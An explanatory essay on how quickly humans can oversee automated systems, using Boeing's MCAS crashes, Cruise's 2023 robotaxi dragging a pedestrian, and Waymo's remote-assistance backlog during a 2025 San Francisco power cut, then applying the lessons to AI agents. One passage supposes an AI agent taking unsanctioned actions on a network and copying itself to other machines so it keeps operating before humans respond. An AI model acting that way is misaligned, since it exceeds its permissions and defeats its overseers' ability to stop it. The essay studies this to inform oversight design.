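Both crews began to counter MCAS, but they needed much longer to understand why it kept activating. Experiments similarly found that drivers were ready to act before they understood the situation. MCAS made the problem worse because each new command interrupted the crews' diagnosis and gave them more work.

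Boeing's assumption held for at least one crew. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, different pilots met the same fault. After several MCAS commands, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor that moves the tail. He turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew then adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely. A safety assessment needs evidence that nearly every crew would manage, and one crew's success doesn't provide it.

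The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it asked the regulator to:

- require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider how every alert that might accompany a fault would affect the pilots' response;
- develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to faults, and then write them into its rules;
- require systems that help pilots see which action is most urgent when several alerts appear at once.

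A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the main investigations of the crashes. The NTSB's recommendations drew on preliminary findings, but the board had direct access to Boeing's safety analysis. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions behind the aircraft's approval and what the crews experienced.

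A developer who relies on a person to stop an AI agent makes the same kind of assumption. To test it, the developer would have to state the response time they assume, in seconds, and then measure how long a person takes when faced with the alarms and conflicting information that a real fault would produce.

### A pullover with a pedestrian under the car

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her as well, stopped with her underneath, and then drove on. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both.

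| Time from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its cameras and microphones |
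| 5.8 s | The software detects a problem with a wheel and begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. Koopman points out that the taxi would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane. The taxi lost about half a second at that point. The two views are compatible, because braking in time required an almost instant reaction. No person could be expected to react that fast, but companies claim fast reactions as one of the main advantages of computer drivers.

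The pullover is a clearer failure. Cruise had programmed its cars to respond differently to different types of collision, and the software misclassified this one as a side impact. The taxi therefore tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The pullover was meant to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that the term means only a stable, stopped state and doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible.

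The taxi moved after a twentieth of a second, although it had much more time than that. Standing still for another ten seconds on a city street with a 25 mph speed limit would probably have added little danger, whereas moving could do severe harm if the software had misclassified the collision. Stopping and then moving can be sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, and after a light knock on the side there is usually no reason to remain there.

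Uber's software had waited when it had no time to spare, while Cruise's software moved when it could have waited, so a fixed delay before every emergency manoeuvre would be a poor rule. It is more useful to compare the harm that could build up during the wait with the harm that a mistaken action could do.

Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again, because its sensors had recently tracked a pedestrian who was hit and then disappeared. The staff might well have refused. According to interview notes quoted in the Quinn Emanuel report, one remote worker saw her thrown onto the taxi's bonnet and another saw that the taxi "was already pulling over to the side". If it had not pulled over, the workers would have connected while it was still stationary.

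### From seeing the accident to understanding it

Although remote staff connected within seconds, Cruise took hours to understand what its taxi had done. At 12:53 a.m., the company published a statement that didn't mention the pullover. Its communications staff had drafted a line saying that the taxi stopped immediately after the impact. An engineer posted the first company-wide message about the dragging in an online chat at 3:45 a.m., six hours and 16 minutes after the accident.

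A contractor at the scene had already photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved. The longest video then available to managers lasted only 14 seconds and didn't show the pullover. A complete video became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify staff until 6:28 because it first processed all the other data from the car. Meanwhile, senior managers had concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision.

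Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it didn't interview the regulators who said that Cruise had misled them. Its finding that nobody intended to deceive the regulators is therefore weaker evidence than the times of messages and videos in company records. Cruise had little to gain from publishing criticism of its "poor leadership" and mistakes in judgement. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October.

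This delay didn't injure the pedestrian further, but if every car in a fleet has the same faulty response to a collision, a similar delay can allow another accident before anyone understands the first one. The company then has to decide with incomplete evidence whether to stop all its cars.

If an AI agent took unsanctioned actions on a computer network, an investigator would likewise need to know when someone understood what the agent had done and when the agent lost the access it was using, as well as how long after the first such action a human first responded. An agent that can copy its work to other machines may keep operating through all of these intervals.

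### Too many requests for the overseers

If every self-driving car needs confirmation from remote staff before it moves in an unclear situation, the company needs enough staff to respond. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some stood waiting and added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

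An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, five requests arrive each minute and almost no car has to wait long. During a power cut, 40 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait 15 minutes for an answer, even though each worker still takes only 30 seconds per request.

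The average response time on ordinary days would not have predicted this. Such averages are useful when cars have problems independently, but a power cut, a flood or a software fault can affect hundreds of them within minutes. In this example, the company would need twice as many staff just to keep the queue from growing, and most of them would have little to do the rest of the time.

The default action matters too. A car that stops and waits at a junction is safer than one that crosses without looking, but a hundred stopped cars can block buses and fire engines. The harm depends on how many other cars have also stopped, so assessing a single car would miss it.

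Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. After the power cut, it revised its emergency procedures and began giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This last change moves part of the decision from the overseer to the car. It should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check at some junctions, so its safety depends on how often those checks caught mistakes.

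The same problem would affect Koopman's proposal less on a normal day, because few cars would have collided and need permission to move. An earthquake could still lead to many requests for permission at once.

### How often such failures happen

Investigators write detailed reports about failures and seldom about uneventful trips. Their reports are strong evidence about how an assumption failed, especially when the times come from a vehicle's own recorder, but they can't show how often it fails.

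The accident in San Francisco was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving, by the company's count. A rate based on one event is very uncertain. If such injuries happen independently, one in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000 miles.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo chose the comparison and has an interest in the result, but a difference this large makes it unlikely that failures of timing make its cars more dangerous than human drivers overall.

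The figure measures the combined result of the cars' software, their fallback manoeuvres and their remote staff, so it doesn't show how well any one of them works. It also leaves out harm without a crash, such as a blocked fire engine. To judge the remote staff, an outsider would need to know how many requests the cars send, how long the slowest answers take when many requests arrive at once, and what the cars do while they wait.
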